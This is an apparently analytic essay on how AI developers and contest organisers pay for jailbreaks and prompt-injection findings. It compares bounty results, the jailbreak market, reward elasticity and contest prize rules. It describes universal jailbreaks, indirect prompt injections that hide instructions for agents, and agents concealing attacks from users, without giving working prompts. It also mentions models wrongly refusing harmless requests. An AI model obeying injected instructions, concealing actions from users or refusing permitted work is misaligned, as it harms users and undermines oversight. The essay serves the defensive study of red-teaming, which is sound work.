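| Public challenge, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours | One |
| Older classifiers, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 queries | Four |
| Exchange classifier, on Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 queries | One |
| Two-stage version, on Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 queries | None within the bounty |
| Production version, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | None |
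| Bounty before Fable 5's launch, 2026 | Over 1,000 hours | None |

The finders estimated that the four universal jailbreaks of the older classifiers took 27 hours on average to find, and that the one that beat the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The best result against the production version was a single attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions and took 30 hours to find.

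### What it means when nobody finds one

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. If testers found one every 333 hours on average, they would find none in 1,000 hours only 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. But the result is also consistent with the rate in the public challenge of February 2025, which produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, testers would find none in 1,000 hours about 76% of the time.

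Small numbers also weaken the comparison between generations of classifiers. If the production version had been as easy to break as the older classifiers, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 198,000 queries. The evidence is somewhat better for attacks that got answers to more than five questions. Testers found 13 of these in the older classifiers. At that rate, they would have found between three and four on average in 198,000 queries to the production version, but they found one. The chance of finding one or none at the old rate is about 12%. These calculations treat every query as an independent attempt. If testers repeat one another's ideas, they try fewer distinct attacks than the number of queries suggests, which makes a null result less informative.

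A bounty also tests a system only against the people who enter. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version, but Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that experts outside the programme had found several, using automated tools and substantial effort. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief first round of testing.

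Some of the difference may come from access. Anthropic has given government testers live classifier scores and documents listing known weaknesses, while participants in the 2024 bounty had a description of the system and learned only which of their answers had passed. Outside attackers have neither the scores nor the documents, so a bounty may be a more realistic test of what they can do. The government tests are better at finding weaknesses that a patient outsider might eventually discover.

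Someone may also find a universal jailbreak and not submit it, because they expect harsh grading or think the jailbreak is worth more than the reward. The company cannot tell this apart from a search that found nothing.

The Fable 5 result also does not cover narrow jailbreaks, such as the one Amazon's researchers found within days of the launch. Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks already in 0DIN's catalogue worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The same catalogue contained 130 jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 that worked on Opus 4.8. The falling number suggests that Anthropic's safeguards were improving, although Fable 5's suspension cut the testing short. Hall does not describe how harmful the outputs were, and 0DIN sells a tool for scanning models, so it benefits when people worry about known jailbreaks.

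On 30 June, when the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three days, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of the model. FAR.AI also found none when it tested the model in July, after its return. Those tests are better evidence, but they relied on publicly documented techniques. The results are consistent with Anthropic's stated goal of making jailbreaks so slow and costly to find that the company can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. They don't show that no universal jailbreak exists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they do.

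### What developers refuse to buy

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which opened on 25 March 2026, pays for reports of AI-specific problems such as hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to Quinn. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy.

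ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes OpenAI as saying that it pays for bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". OpenAI won't pay, for example, for jailbreaks that produce rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. Paying for those would overwhelm the triage team with reports of little value. This reasoning is weaker for dangerous jailbreaks, and OpenAI does not apply it to all of them. Its biology programme pays for a universal jailbreak without requiring the finder to supply a fix. In practice, OpenAI pays when the possible harm is severe and it can control who submits.

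Anthropic's security bounty has a similar exclusion. Anthropic asks people to report jailbreaks to a separate email address. On 30 June 2026, it also opened a HackerOne programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, but neither post announcing it lists a reward. The draft severity scale that Anthropic published alongside the programme could one day be used to set rewards.

Google pays up to $20,000 for other flaws in its AI products but nothing for jailbreaks, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks. Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security problems, and the institute found no relevant programme at xAI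 or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu. OpenAI announced its first biology bounty round that month, too late to be included in the comparison.

Developers pay much more readily for ordinary security flaws than for jailbreaks. OpenAI raised its top security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported another increase in November 2026. The top payout, including bonuses, is now more than three times the reward for a universal biological jailbreak.

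Comparing the two maximums exaggerates the difference, since only an exceptional flaw can earn $172,000. A critical flaw in ChatGPT or another core product normally has a base reward of up to $30,000, which is less than the $50,000 for a jailbreak. The larger difference is that the security programme rewards a wider range of work, with set rewards for medium, high and critical flaws and extra pay for well-documented reports and loyalty. OpenAI also promised to make up the difference on bounties it had awarded in the 30 days before the increase. Searchers who come to expect this have less reason to hold back a finding in the hope of a higher reward.

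An AI company probably has a stronger motive to pay for reports of security flaws than for jailbreaks, because a break-in would harm its own systems and customers, while a jailbreak mostly harms outsiders.

### Selling to a third party

Searchers whom the developers turn away can sell to 0DIN, which buys jailbreaks of other companies' models and belongs to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Anyone can register, but sellers must provide photo identification to be paid and must not be under US sanctions or work for the affected company. By June 2026, 0DIN accepted jailbreaks of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

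Information is hard to sell because a buyer can't judge it without seeing it, and has less reason to pay after seeing it. 0DIN reduces this problem by first asking for a summary that leaves out the details. Within three working days it tells the searcher whether the finding qualifies and roughly how much it might pay, and the searcher then decides whether to hand over the rest. 0DIN tries to verify the finding within two weeks and pays within 30 days of agreeing a contract. It still sets the amount at its own discretion, but the searcher has a better idea of the likely reward before committing than under either developer's programme.

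0DIN's prices are much lower. Under terms updated in October 2026, rewards run from $500 for low-severity findings to $15,000 for severe ones. Jailbreaks can start at any severity from low to high, and rewards at the high level are usually capped at $5,000. The programme's price list, *Program Scope*, gave a narrower range of $500 to $1,000 for jailbreaks in June 2026. At $50 an hour, $1,000 covers 20 hours of work, and only if the search is certain to succeed. Like other modest bounties, these are more likely to attract jailbreaks people have already found than to prompt long new searches.

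0DIN is more generous than most bounties to people who report a finding after someone else. For a low-severity finding, the first reporter gets the full reward, the second gets half and the third gets a fifth. For more serious findings, reporters who submit within seven days of the first share the reward. This lowers the risk of going unpaid because someone else reported first, though the finding must still be new to the developer and the public.

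Selling a jailbreak to 0DIN doesn't guarantee that the model's developer will fix it. 0DIN tries to send the developer an overview, and the developer can choose to receive the full report. 0DIN also adds the technique to its catalogue and tries it on each new model, as it did with Fable 5. One purchased technique can therefore be useful against many companies' models for years.

### The June 2026 critique

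*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that existing programmes are too narrow and pay too little. Its main evidence is that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, and that the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. If that average held for all six, OpenAI had spent $1,500 on rewards. The essay also objects to the rule that a flaw must work at least half the time, to closed admission, and to the lack of public information about which reports OpenAI had rejected and why.

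OpenAI announced the programme on 25 March 2026, not in July 2025 as the essay says. July 2025 is when the company announced its first biology round. Six rewards in about three months is low, but much less striking than six in nearly a year. The programme also excludes jailbreaks, so the figures are weak evidence of how OpenAI treats people who find them. According to the essay, the most likely reason so few people were paid is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust.

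OpenAI applies the 50% reproducibility threshold only to attacks that hijack someone else's agent or steal data through it. Elsewhere it asks for consistent reproduction, and the essay quotes a further rule that allows unreliable exploits if their impact is high. A threshold keeps the triage team from spending days trying to repeat a fluke. A rule that weighed reliability against harm would also cover dangerous flaws that work only occasionally, but it would cause more disputes over grading.

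The essay also criticised the biology bounty for offering only $25,000, covering only GPT-5.5 in Codex and lasting about three months. A few weeks later, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward, but participants still have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Developers have practical reasons to restrict admission. In HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic explained that starting with invited researchers would let it refine its processes and give timely feedback. Vetting also matters when participants are trying to extract dangerous information, and Anthropic considered ethical judgement when it chose people in 2024. But its selection was a poor guide to who would do the work, since fewer than half of the 405 people it invited became active.

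The essay suggests admitting more people and having language models grade their attempts. Anthropic's public challenge had already shown that this could work. An automatic grader handled hundreds of thousands of chats with a low error rate, and participants found a universal jailbreak within a week. Only four participants passed every level, so Anthropic's staff had few cases to review when deciding whose jailbreaks were universal.

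## How the supply of findings responds to rewards and to harder targets

Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised their rewards for universal jailbreaks, but each also changed its models and safeguards, so we can't tell from their results how many more jailbreaks the extra money brought in. Economists measure how supply responds to rewards as the elasticity of supply, here the percentage change in findings divided by the percentage change in reward. If doubling a reward brings in 50% more findings, the elasticity is 0.5. The best estimates come from bounties for software bugs.

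### What happened when Google tripled its top reward

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty from $31,337 to $101,010, after leaving rewards almost unchanged since 2013. It did not raise rewards for bugs in its least important products. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal records to compare the bugs it received before and after the change, covering 957 bugs that 487 people found in 2023 and 2024. The researchers, who work at Google, counted each underlying flaw once and left out bugs from special grants and live events. They ended the study period with 2024 because rival companies then began raising their own rewards and AI tools for writing reports became popular.

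The elasticities are based on the average amount Google paid per bug, not the advertised maximum. The analysis also distinguishes three overlapping kinds of valuable bug. Top-tier bugs affect Google's most sensitive products, high-severity bugs allow the most damaging attacks, and high-merit bugs come from reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional.

| Kind of bug | Change in bugs per month | Change in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
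|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | +37% | +177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High severity | +55% | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | +211% | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Top tier | roughly +900% | roughly +120% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The percentages for top-tier bugs are approximate, since they are worked out from other published figures.

Google received about 48 bugs a month after it raised rewards in July 2024, up from 35, but the evidence that higher rewards caused this increase is weak. Wang and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the change and estimated a jump of 10 bugs a month between them, with a 95% interval from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28. The overall increase also disappears if they leave out bugs in Google Cloud, which had made up about 40% of the total. Google gave Cloud its own bounty in October 2024, and the publicity may have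 attracted people. In December it offered a large grant to some of its best bug hunters, which drew them away from ordinary work on the other products.

The evidence is better for top-tier bugs. The estimated jump was 2.3 a month, and a jump that large would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The increase remained when the team left out Cloud, and two other Google programmes with unchanged rewards had no similar increase. But the counts are very small, which is why the interval around 7.24 is so wide. Google went from receiving about one top-tier bug every three months to just over three a month, or about 20 in half a year. Google also redrew its product categories in the July 2024 reward table, so part of the jump could come from reviewers labelling bugs differently. The high-merit estimate doesn't depend on those categories, but its interval includes weak responses as well as strong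 ones.

A low elasticity makes additional findings expensive, because the sponsor also pays the higher price for findings it would have received anyway. Google's monthly payments for high-severity bugs rose from about $23,000 to $116,000, and it received 5.5 more of these bugs a month. Each additional one therefore cost about $17,000, more than twice the new average payment of $7,558. Each additional high-merit bug also cost about $17,000, but that was only 29% above the average payment for a high-merit bug.

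In the two programmes that did not change their rewards, the average payment still rose by 76%, presumably because people reported different kinds of bugs. Some of the 177% rise in the main programme probably has the same cause. If so, the reward for a given bug rose by less than 177%, and 0.21 understates how strongly people responded.

### Who found the additional bugs

After the reward increase, the number of first-time participants each month stayed about the same, and most newcomers never found a real bug. But a small group of newcomers found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of this group had come from Google's other programmes.

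Veterans, meaning anyone who had taken part before the change, accounted for a much larger share of the increase in top-tier and high-merit bugs than of the increase in the total. Bugs in ordinary Google products fell from about 29% of the total to 14%. Many veterans apparently already had the skill to find top-tier bugs and started looking for them when the pay improved.

Wang and colleagues explain this pattern by distinguishing professional from incidental bug hunters. Incidental hunters come across bugs while using a product or look for them as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but higher rewards beyond that hardly affect them. Professionals rely on bounties for income and go where the pay is best. Most hunters are incidental, which would explain why the number of participants barely changed.

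The data don't show why the newcomers were productive. They may have been more skilled than earlier newcomers, they may have worked harder because the rewards were higher, or Google may have attracted them from rival companies. If they came from rivals, an elasticity measured at one company overstates how much the supply of findings would grow if every company raised its rewards at once.

The researchers also warn that a serious bug can take months to find, so six months may be too short to see the full response. Google's products and the stock of undiscovered bugs in them changed during the study. The researchers could not rule out changes in what private brokers offered for the same bugs, or establish which bugs Google's own engineers would have found anyway. By late 2025, finds of top-tier and high-merit bugs had tapered off. The higher rewards may have prompted people to clear a backlog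 of bugs within their reach, leaving ones that were harder to find.

### Why an earlier study found a weak response

Before the Google study, the main estimate of the elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2, from Sridhar and Ng's *Hacking for good* (2021). They used HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, which covered more than 50,000 valid reports. Half of the programmes paid less than $367 per bug, and the typical programme received four valid reports a month. The estimates suggest that if a typical programme doubled its bounty, it would receive about one extra report every two months. Sridhar and Ng concluded that most participants care more about experience, reputation or doing good than about money, so even companies with small budgets can benefit from a bounty.

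This result is closer to Google's than it seems, since Google's elasticity for all bugs was 0.21. The high figures appear only when the most valuable bugs are counted separately, which Sridhar and Ng couldn't do because they had no measure of severity. They thought the lack of this measure made their estimate too low. Serious bugs pay more but take longer to find, so a programme with high average payments may receive few reports even if the pay is attracting people.

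HackerOne staff told Sridhar and Ng that beginners hardly react to price because they are eager for exposure, while the best hackers react more because they have other opportunities.

The dollar size of the increase probably matters too. Doubling a $367 bounty adds less than a skilled person might earn in a day, so it is unlikely to change anyone's plans, whereas Google added almost $70,000 to its top reward. The two studies also made different comparisons. Sridhar and Ng compared many programmes and months, and even their fullest model left about 60% of the variation in reports unexplained. Wang and colleagues followed one programme through a single large change, which makes the cause easier to identify but the result harder to generalise.

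### Falling returns and the pull of new programmes

A sponsor can also get more findings by attracting more people. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne up to February 2016. A programme with twice as many participants found about 2.1 times as many bugs. This doesn't prove that doubling the participants would double the finds, because a company with many easy bugs also attracts more people.

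Each person's luck in any one programme soon ran out. Let k be the number of bugs that someone has found in a programme. Total earnings rose in proportion to k^1.40, partly because later bugs paid more, but the chance of getting as far as k bugs fell in proportion to k^1.85. Multiplying the two gives:

Expected payoff in one programme ∝ k^1.40 × k^(−1.85) = k^(−0.45)

At ten bugs, this payoff is about 35% of what it is at one. For someone who searches across all the programmes, the same calculation gives k^0.19, so the payoff at ten bugs is about 55% higher than at one. The calculation leaves out the time spent searching, but it explains why bug hunters move between programmes. Maillart and colleagues suggest that each person brings a particular set of skills and habits, finds the bugs that suit them, and then has little left to find. They advise companies to put more effort into recruiting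 new people than into keeping those who have already done well.

Programmes as a whole also produce fewer findings as they age. The rate of discovery fell roughly in inverse proportion to the time since launch raised to the power 0.4, so the weekly total in week ten was about 40% of the total in week one. In later data, Sridhar and Ng also found that programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th percentile. A company can offset this by adding new products for people to test or by raising its rewards.

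The studies disagree about whether new programmes take people away from old ones. In Maillart and colleagues' simplest model, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Sridhar and Ng's objection, that companies might launch bounties because they had seen existing ones doing well, can't explain this result because it would make launches coincide with more reports. Their own estimate was also negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Sridhar's earlier thesis, *Hacking for Good*, concluded that new programmes do reduce reports to existing ones. The article may differ from the thesis because it includes private programmes, whose invited participants may be less likely to leave. Some movement towards new programmes seems likely, but its size is unclear.

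### What it costs to break a harder model

Whether a search is worthwhile depends on how long it takes as well as on the reward. Safeguards on the best-defended models have improved quickly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though testers still broke every system they tried. For a searcher who values an hour at $50, that increase raises the cost of a jailbreak from about $8 to $350.

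The increase was uneven. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, since differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. Davies attributes the gains to developers' engineering work on safeguards. A developer that has done little of this work can therefore still get plenty of findings cheaply, even if its model is among the most capable.

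Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in October 2026 that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). When the company launched its contest platform in September 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. The most successful was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking models. Contests now often involve AI agents that browse the web and use other software, and setting up the tests and attacks takes more technical skill.

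About 15,000 people joined the platform's Discord channel in its early days, and the number hasn't fallen. Fredrikson said it would have if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep people interested. Membership of a chat channel is a poor measure of how many people can break a hardened model, so the figure is compatible with his claim that good testers are scarce. He has a commercial reason to emphasise that scarcity, because his company supplies testers to AI developers. Still, he thinks that an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience, and Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates. If he is right, training as well as money could increase the supply of good testers.

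In July, FAR.AI tested four leading models with several hundred thousand automated prompts to estimate how hard they are to jailbreak. It calculated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
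| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,000, none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,000, none found |

These prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they exclude the skilled work of building those tools. FAR.AI cautions that the prices measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what anyone would pay for it. The $14,000 is a minimum, based on how much testing FAR.AI did without success, and the true cost could be far higher. The figures also assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from what worked found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

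The prices are rough estimates, but they differ enough that the same bounty would have very different effects on different models. A $500 reward is more than eight times the cost of breaking Grok 4.5. An open bounty of that size would probably bring in hundreds of jailbreaks, and the sponsor's main problem would be telling which ones were distinct. OpenAI's $50,000 reward is about three and a half times the minimum cost of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol, but the search could still lose money. Nobody knows how far the real cost exceeds that minimum, or whether these tools would ever find a universal jailbreak.

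### Cheaper searches and floods of weak reports

AI tools make searching for flaws easier, whereas better safeguards make it harder. They also make it easier to write a report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Turso, a database company, closed its bounty in May 2026 after a flood of such reports. It said that a submission might take a minute to generate but hours to read and check, IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* reported.

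The payoff model explains why money attracts these reports. At $50 an hour, a minute of a person's time is worth about 83 cents, so if a bounty pays $1,000, a report that takes a minute is worth sending even if its chance of success is 1 in 1,200. The sender does almost none of the work of checking the 1,199 reports that fail for each one that succeeds.

The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer program maintained by a small team. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, first tried to keep the bounty while discouraging careless reports. As LWN recounts, he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, and they admitted it in three or four reports before they stopped. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026. The project briefly took reports on GitHub, then returned to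 HackerOne on 1 March without reward money, as he explained in *curl security moves again* (2026).

The reports kept coming, and their quality improved. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. He no longer considered weak reports a problem. By May the team was receiving more than one report a day, most of them long and detailed. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that he was working more than ever and that his wife had become worried about his hours.

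It is unclear whether removing the money solved curl's problem. People who sent in guesses for cash had less reason to bother, while those who wanted credit or cared about the software could carry on. But AI models also became much better at finding bugs during those months, and there is no similar project that kept its bounty to compare with curl. The episode does show that a widely used program can receive many valid reports without paying for them, and that better reports don't necessarily reduce the workload, since somebody has to fix every real bug.

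Google's experience suggests that better AI models have not by themselves ended the flood of invalid reports. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products, though people could still report attacks on the way the software is built and distributed. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quotes Google's explanation that automated submissions had risen sharply and "the vast majority" were not valid. Wang and colleagues had used the programme as one of their two comparisons, so within two years of their study AI had changed even the part of the market that seemed stable. Google promised an update in early 2027.

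Other sponsors have stopped paying or taking reports. In March 2026, HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which began in 2013. It said that AI had sped up discovery and that it needed to rethink incentives for both finding and fixing bugs. Intel suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*, experts suspect that AI-generated reports were the reason, but Intel has not confirmed this.

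Some companies have changed what they pay for instead. In May, GitHub replaced cash with merchandise for low-risk findings. Google cut some rewards for Chrome browser bugs to a tenth of their former level, SecurityWeek reported, but kept its reward of up to $250,000 for a complete chain of flaws that takes over the browser. Google also said it would favour kinds of bugs that are still hard to find with AI tools. It still expects to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. These changes fit the elasticity estimates. If ordinary findings are plentiful and their supply responds weakly to price, a sponsor loses little by paying less for them and can save its money for rare ones.

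Weak reports can also reduce the supply of good ones. Shubham Shah, a security researcher, told IT Brew that weak reports keep companies from learning about serious flaws in time, and that skilled hackers will lose motivation if the platforms become worse to use. Sridhar and Ng point out that delays in fixing reported flaws also waste skilled people's time, because others can spend hours finding the same flaws and earn nothing.

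Using AI to sort the reports worked poorly with the models of 2025. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on reports that HackerOne had made public. GPT-5 recognised 91% of valid reports but only 28% of invalid ones. At those rates, if 150 of 1,000 reports were valid, it would discard about 13 valid reports and leave people about 750 to read, more than 600 of them invalid. Giving models a list of common reasons for rejection improved the results, and newer models may do better.

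Companies can use the same tools on their own software, which makes outsiders less necessary. TechRadar reported that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 monthly update and 966 in September's. Microsoft began using Anthropic's Mythos model around April. As a company finds more bugs itself, more of the reports it gets from outsiders are duplicates.

### Which findings carry over to jailbreaks

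Results are almost certainly concentrated among a few skilled people in jailbreaking too. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, only four of the 339 participants passed every level. A developer that wants universal jailbreaks of a hardened model should therefore care less about the number of applicants than about offering a reward high enough to interest the few who might succeed. Narrow jailbreaks are more like ordinary bugs. Hobbyists already produce them for free, so paying more would probably bring in few that the developer would not otherwise hear about.

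Open jailbreak bounties could also attract floods of reports, though probably of a different kind. An automatic grader like the one in Anthropic's challenge could easily discard most fake jailbreaks, but somebody would still have to decide which of the working ones were duplicates.

No one has measured the elasticity for universal jailbreaks, and doing so would be hard. Suppose a programme receives one a year on average and doubles its reward. It would then receive about 1.2 a year if the elasticity matched the one Google found for high-severity bugs, or about 2.3 if it matched the one for high-merit bugs. Counts this small vary so much by chance that it would take about six years to tell the two apart, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then. A developer could learn faster by also counting partial successes, such as techniques that get answers to half of the test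 questions.

Google's result also depended on there being valuable bugs that skilled people could find once they tried, as some of its veteran bug hunters evidently could. If a model's safeguards leave only jailbreaks that take thousands of hours to find, a higher reward may lead to more searching but no more findings, at least for a long time.

It is also unclear whether jailbreak programmes slow down with age as software bounties do. A new model or classifier gives people something new to test, much as a new programme does. But if a searcher's favourite techniques have stopped working on one well-defended model, they may fail on the next one too.

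AI developers could compete for searchers more than software companies do. Hardly anyone moved between Google's programmes, probably because they covered different kinds of software that required different knowledge. But someone who has learned to jailbreak one language model can try the same skills on another the same day. If OpenAI raises its reward, some of the additional searchers may be leaving Anthropic's programme, so the total number of jailbreaks that developers learn about could rise much less than OpenAI's results suggest.

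## Prize contests and leaderboards

AI developers can avoid bidding against one another for the same searchers by sponsoring a contest together. A standing bounty has no closing date, and its sponsor doesn't know how much it will spend. In a contest, the sponsors set the dates and the total prize money in advance, and that total stays the same however many entrants succeed. Entrants bear the uncertainty instead, because they compete for shares of the money and their earnings depend on how well everyone else does. They also attack the same models during the same few weeks, so the sponsors can compare models, which they couldn't do with a bounty on one company's product.

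Most large contests now test AI agents. Some tasks are jailbreaks, in which the entrant persuades the agent to break its rules. Others are indirect prompt injections, in which the entrant hides instructions in something the agent will read. Organisers call any accepted success a "break", and their totals often combine the two types.

### How organisers judge entries

Small events can use human judges. Under the rules of the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile industry trade body GSMA, each 25-minute session has 20 to 30 participants. Three randomly assigned judges review each completed task, and two must approve it.

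Larger contests rely on automatic judges. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by Gray Swan in which most scenarios had two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. A language model then scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack from the user, with a pass mark of about seven. Checking whether an agent forwarded a file is much easier than grading instructions for a weapon, which is one reason contests work well for testing agents.

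Entrants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it, yet the judges rejected about seven in eight submissions. An organiser can afford to judge that many doubtful submissions only if judging costs almost nothing. Automatic judges make mistakes, so Gray Swan let entrants in its 2025 agent contest appeal to experts from the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart.

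Gray Swan hides the models' names in its contests. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participant a different set of aliases, so that a model's reputation would not affect whether participants attacked it.

### What each prize rule rewards

The 2025 agent contest combined almost every kind of prize. According to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, $86,000 of the $171,800 pool was for entrants ranked by their number of breaks. Another $45,000 was to be split equally among the breaks. These two rules motivate different people, as a hypothetical contest with four entrants and $10,000 in prizes shows.

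| Entrant | Breaks | Ranked prizes | Equal share per break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| B | 45 | $2,000 | $4,500 |
| C | 4 | $1,000 | $400 |
| D | 1 | $0 | $100 |

If B finds six more breaks, B overtakes A and gains $5,000 under the ranked prizes. Under equal shares, the same six breaks bring B only $311, partly because each new break lowers the value of the 45 that B already has. Six more breaks leave C in third place and earn C nothing under the ranked prizes, but $543 under equal shares. A winner-takes-most contest therefore gets the most effort from close rivals near the top, while those far behind have reason to quit or gamble on an unusual idea. Equal shares keep mid-ranked entrants working, but they also reward anyone who collects easy breaks in bulk.

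Gray Swan spread its ranked prizes widely. The overall ranking paid $45,000 across the top 100 people, and the weekly rankings paid the top 40 or 60. Other prize money was split equally among breaks. In the rules' example, $15,000 divided among 3,000 breaks came to $5 each. Gray Swan paid people only once their total winnings reached $100, and smaller amounts carried over to later contests. This reduced the number of small payments and gave casual entrants a reason to return.

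Each person could count only one break for each combination of model and target behaviour. This stopped people from getting credit for repeating the same success, but someone with a widely effective technique could still score on many models. The rule rewards breadth, which is useful to a sponsor worried about universal jailbreaks, but it gives no extra credit for a new idea.

A first-break bonus rewards the first person to break a particular target. Gray Swan paid $300 to the first person to break a given model on every target behaviour released that week. An entrant who was strong on one model could win the bonus without ranking high overall. Bonuses on models that were harder to break stayed available for longer, which gave people a reason to try them. Once someone had claimed a bonus, it no longer gave others a reason to continue.

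Speed also decided ties in the rankings. Breaking ties this way encourages people to submit findings at once, so sponsors hear about them sooner, but it favours people who are free on the opening day and techniques they already know. For a small contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2025, Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* promised four prizes of $250 for attacks that impressed a panel, and said that the contest would reward creativity and persistence over speed. A panel can recognise an interesting idea that a count of successful breaks would miss, but entrants find it harder to predict what will win.

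Contests can also weight scores by difficulty. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest from December 2024 to February 2025 in which researchers attacked specific defences against prompt injection. Microsoft gave more points for harder levels and used speed only to rank teams tied for the top four places. Such weights make it less profitable to collect easy breaks.

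Weekly releases keep a contest from effectively ending long before its deadline. Gray Swan added new behaviours and models in four waves, with separate prizes for the early waves, so latecomers could still win and the leaders had to keep working. CrowdStrike, a security company, used stages that unlock in order for a $100,000 contest it announced in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). Beginners learn as they play through the stages, but skilled people have to finish the easy tasks before they reach anything informative.

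The smaller prizes in the 2025 contest had other purposes. Gray Swan reserved $5,000 for the first 50 newcomers to score a break, at $100 each. It offered $10,000 to the people who found the largest number of harmless requests that models wrongly refused. Without a prize for finding wrongful refusals, a model that refused everything would look like the best one in a contest.

Entrants also had to keep their jailbreaks private until 30 days after the contest. This prevents people from copying one another, so the sponsors get more independent searches for the same prize money.

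### From HackAPrompt to contests for agents

The organisers of HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, wrote ten challenges that they believed were robust. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports that competitors solved nine within days and that nobody solved the tenth. Shorter prompts scored higher, so entrants could still improve their rank by shortening prompts that already worked, which raises scores without revealing many new weaknesses. Some built partly automated tools for this, and the heaviest optimisation came near the deadline.

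HackAPrompt shows how much a contest's success rate depends on which prompts the organisers count. Of the 41,596 prompts that people submitted, 83.2% worked, compared with only 7.7% of the 560,161 prompts they tried in the practice area. Neither figure measures how likely a typical attacker is to succeed.

According to its organisers, a later series of HackAPrompt contests has given away more than $100,000 in prizes, with OpenAI among the sponsors. The organisers published every submission from one track, named after the jailbreaker Pliny.

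At DEF CON's Generative Red Team Challenge in August 2023, visitors had short timed sessions with chatbots from several developers and earned points for each success. Stormrae (2026), a company that runs its own contests, puts the number of participants at roughly 2,500. Short sessions suit quick tricks and introduce many people to the subject, but a hardened model may take many hours to break.

The 2024 exercise instead paid cash for written flaw reports showing that OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, behaved in ways its documentation didn't disclose. A single striking answer was weak evidence for such a claim, so the rule rewarded people who gathered several examples and explained the pattern. But someone has to read and judge each report, so this format is harder to scale than an automatic count of breaks.

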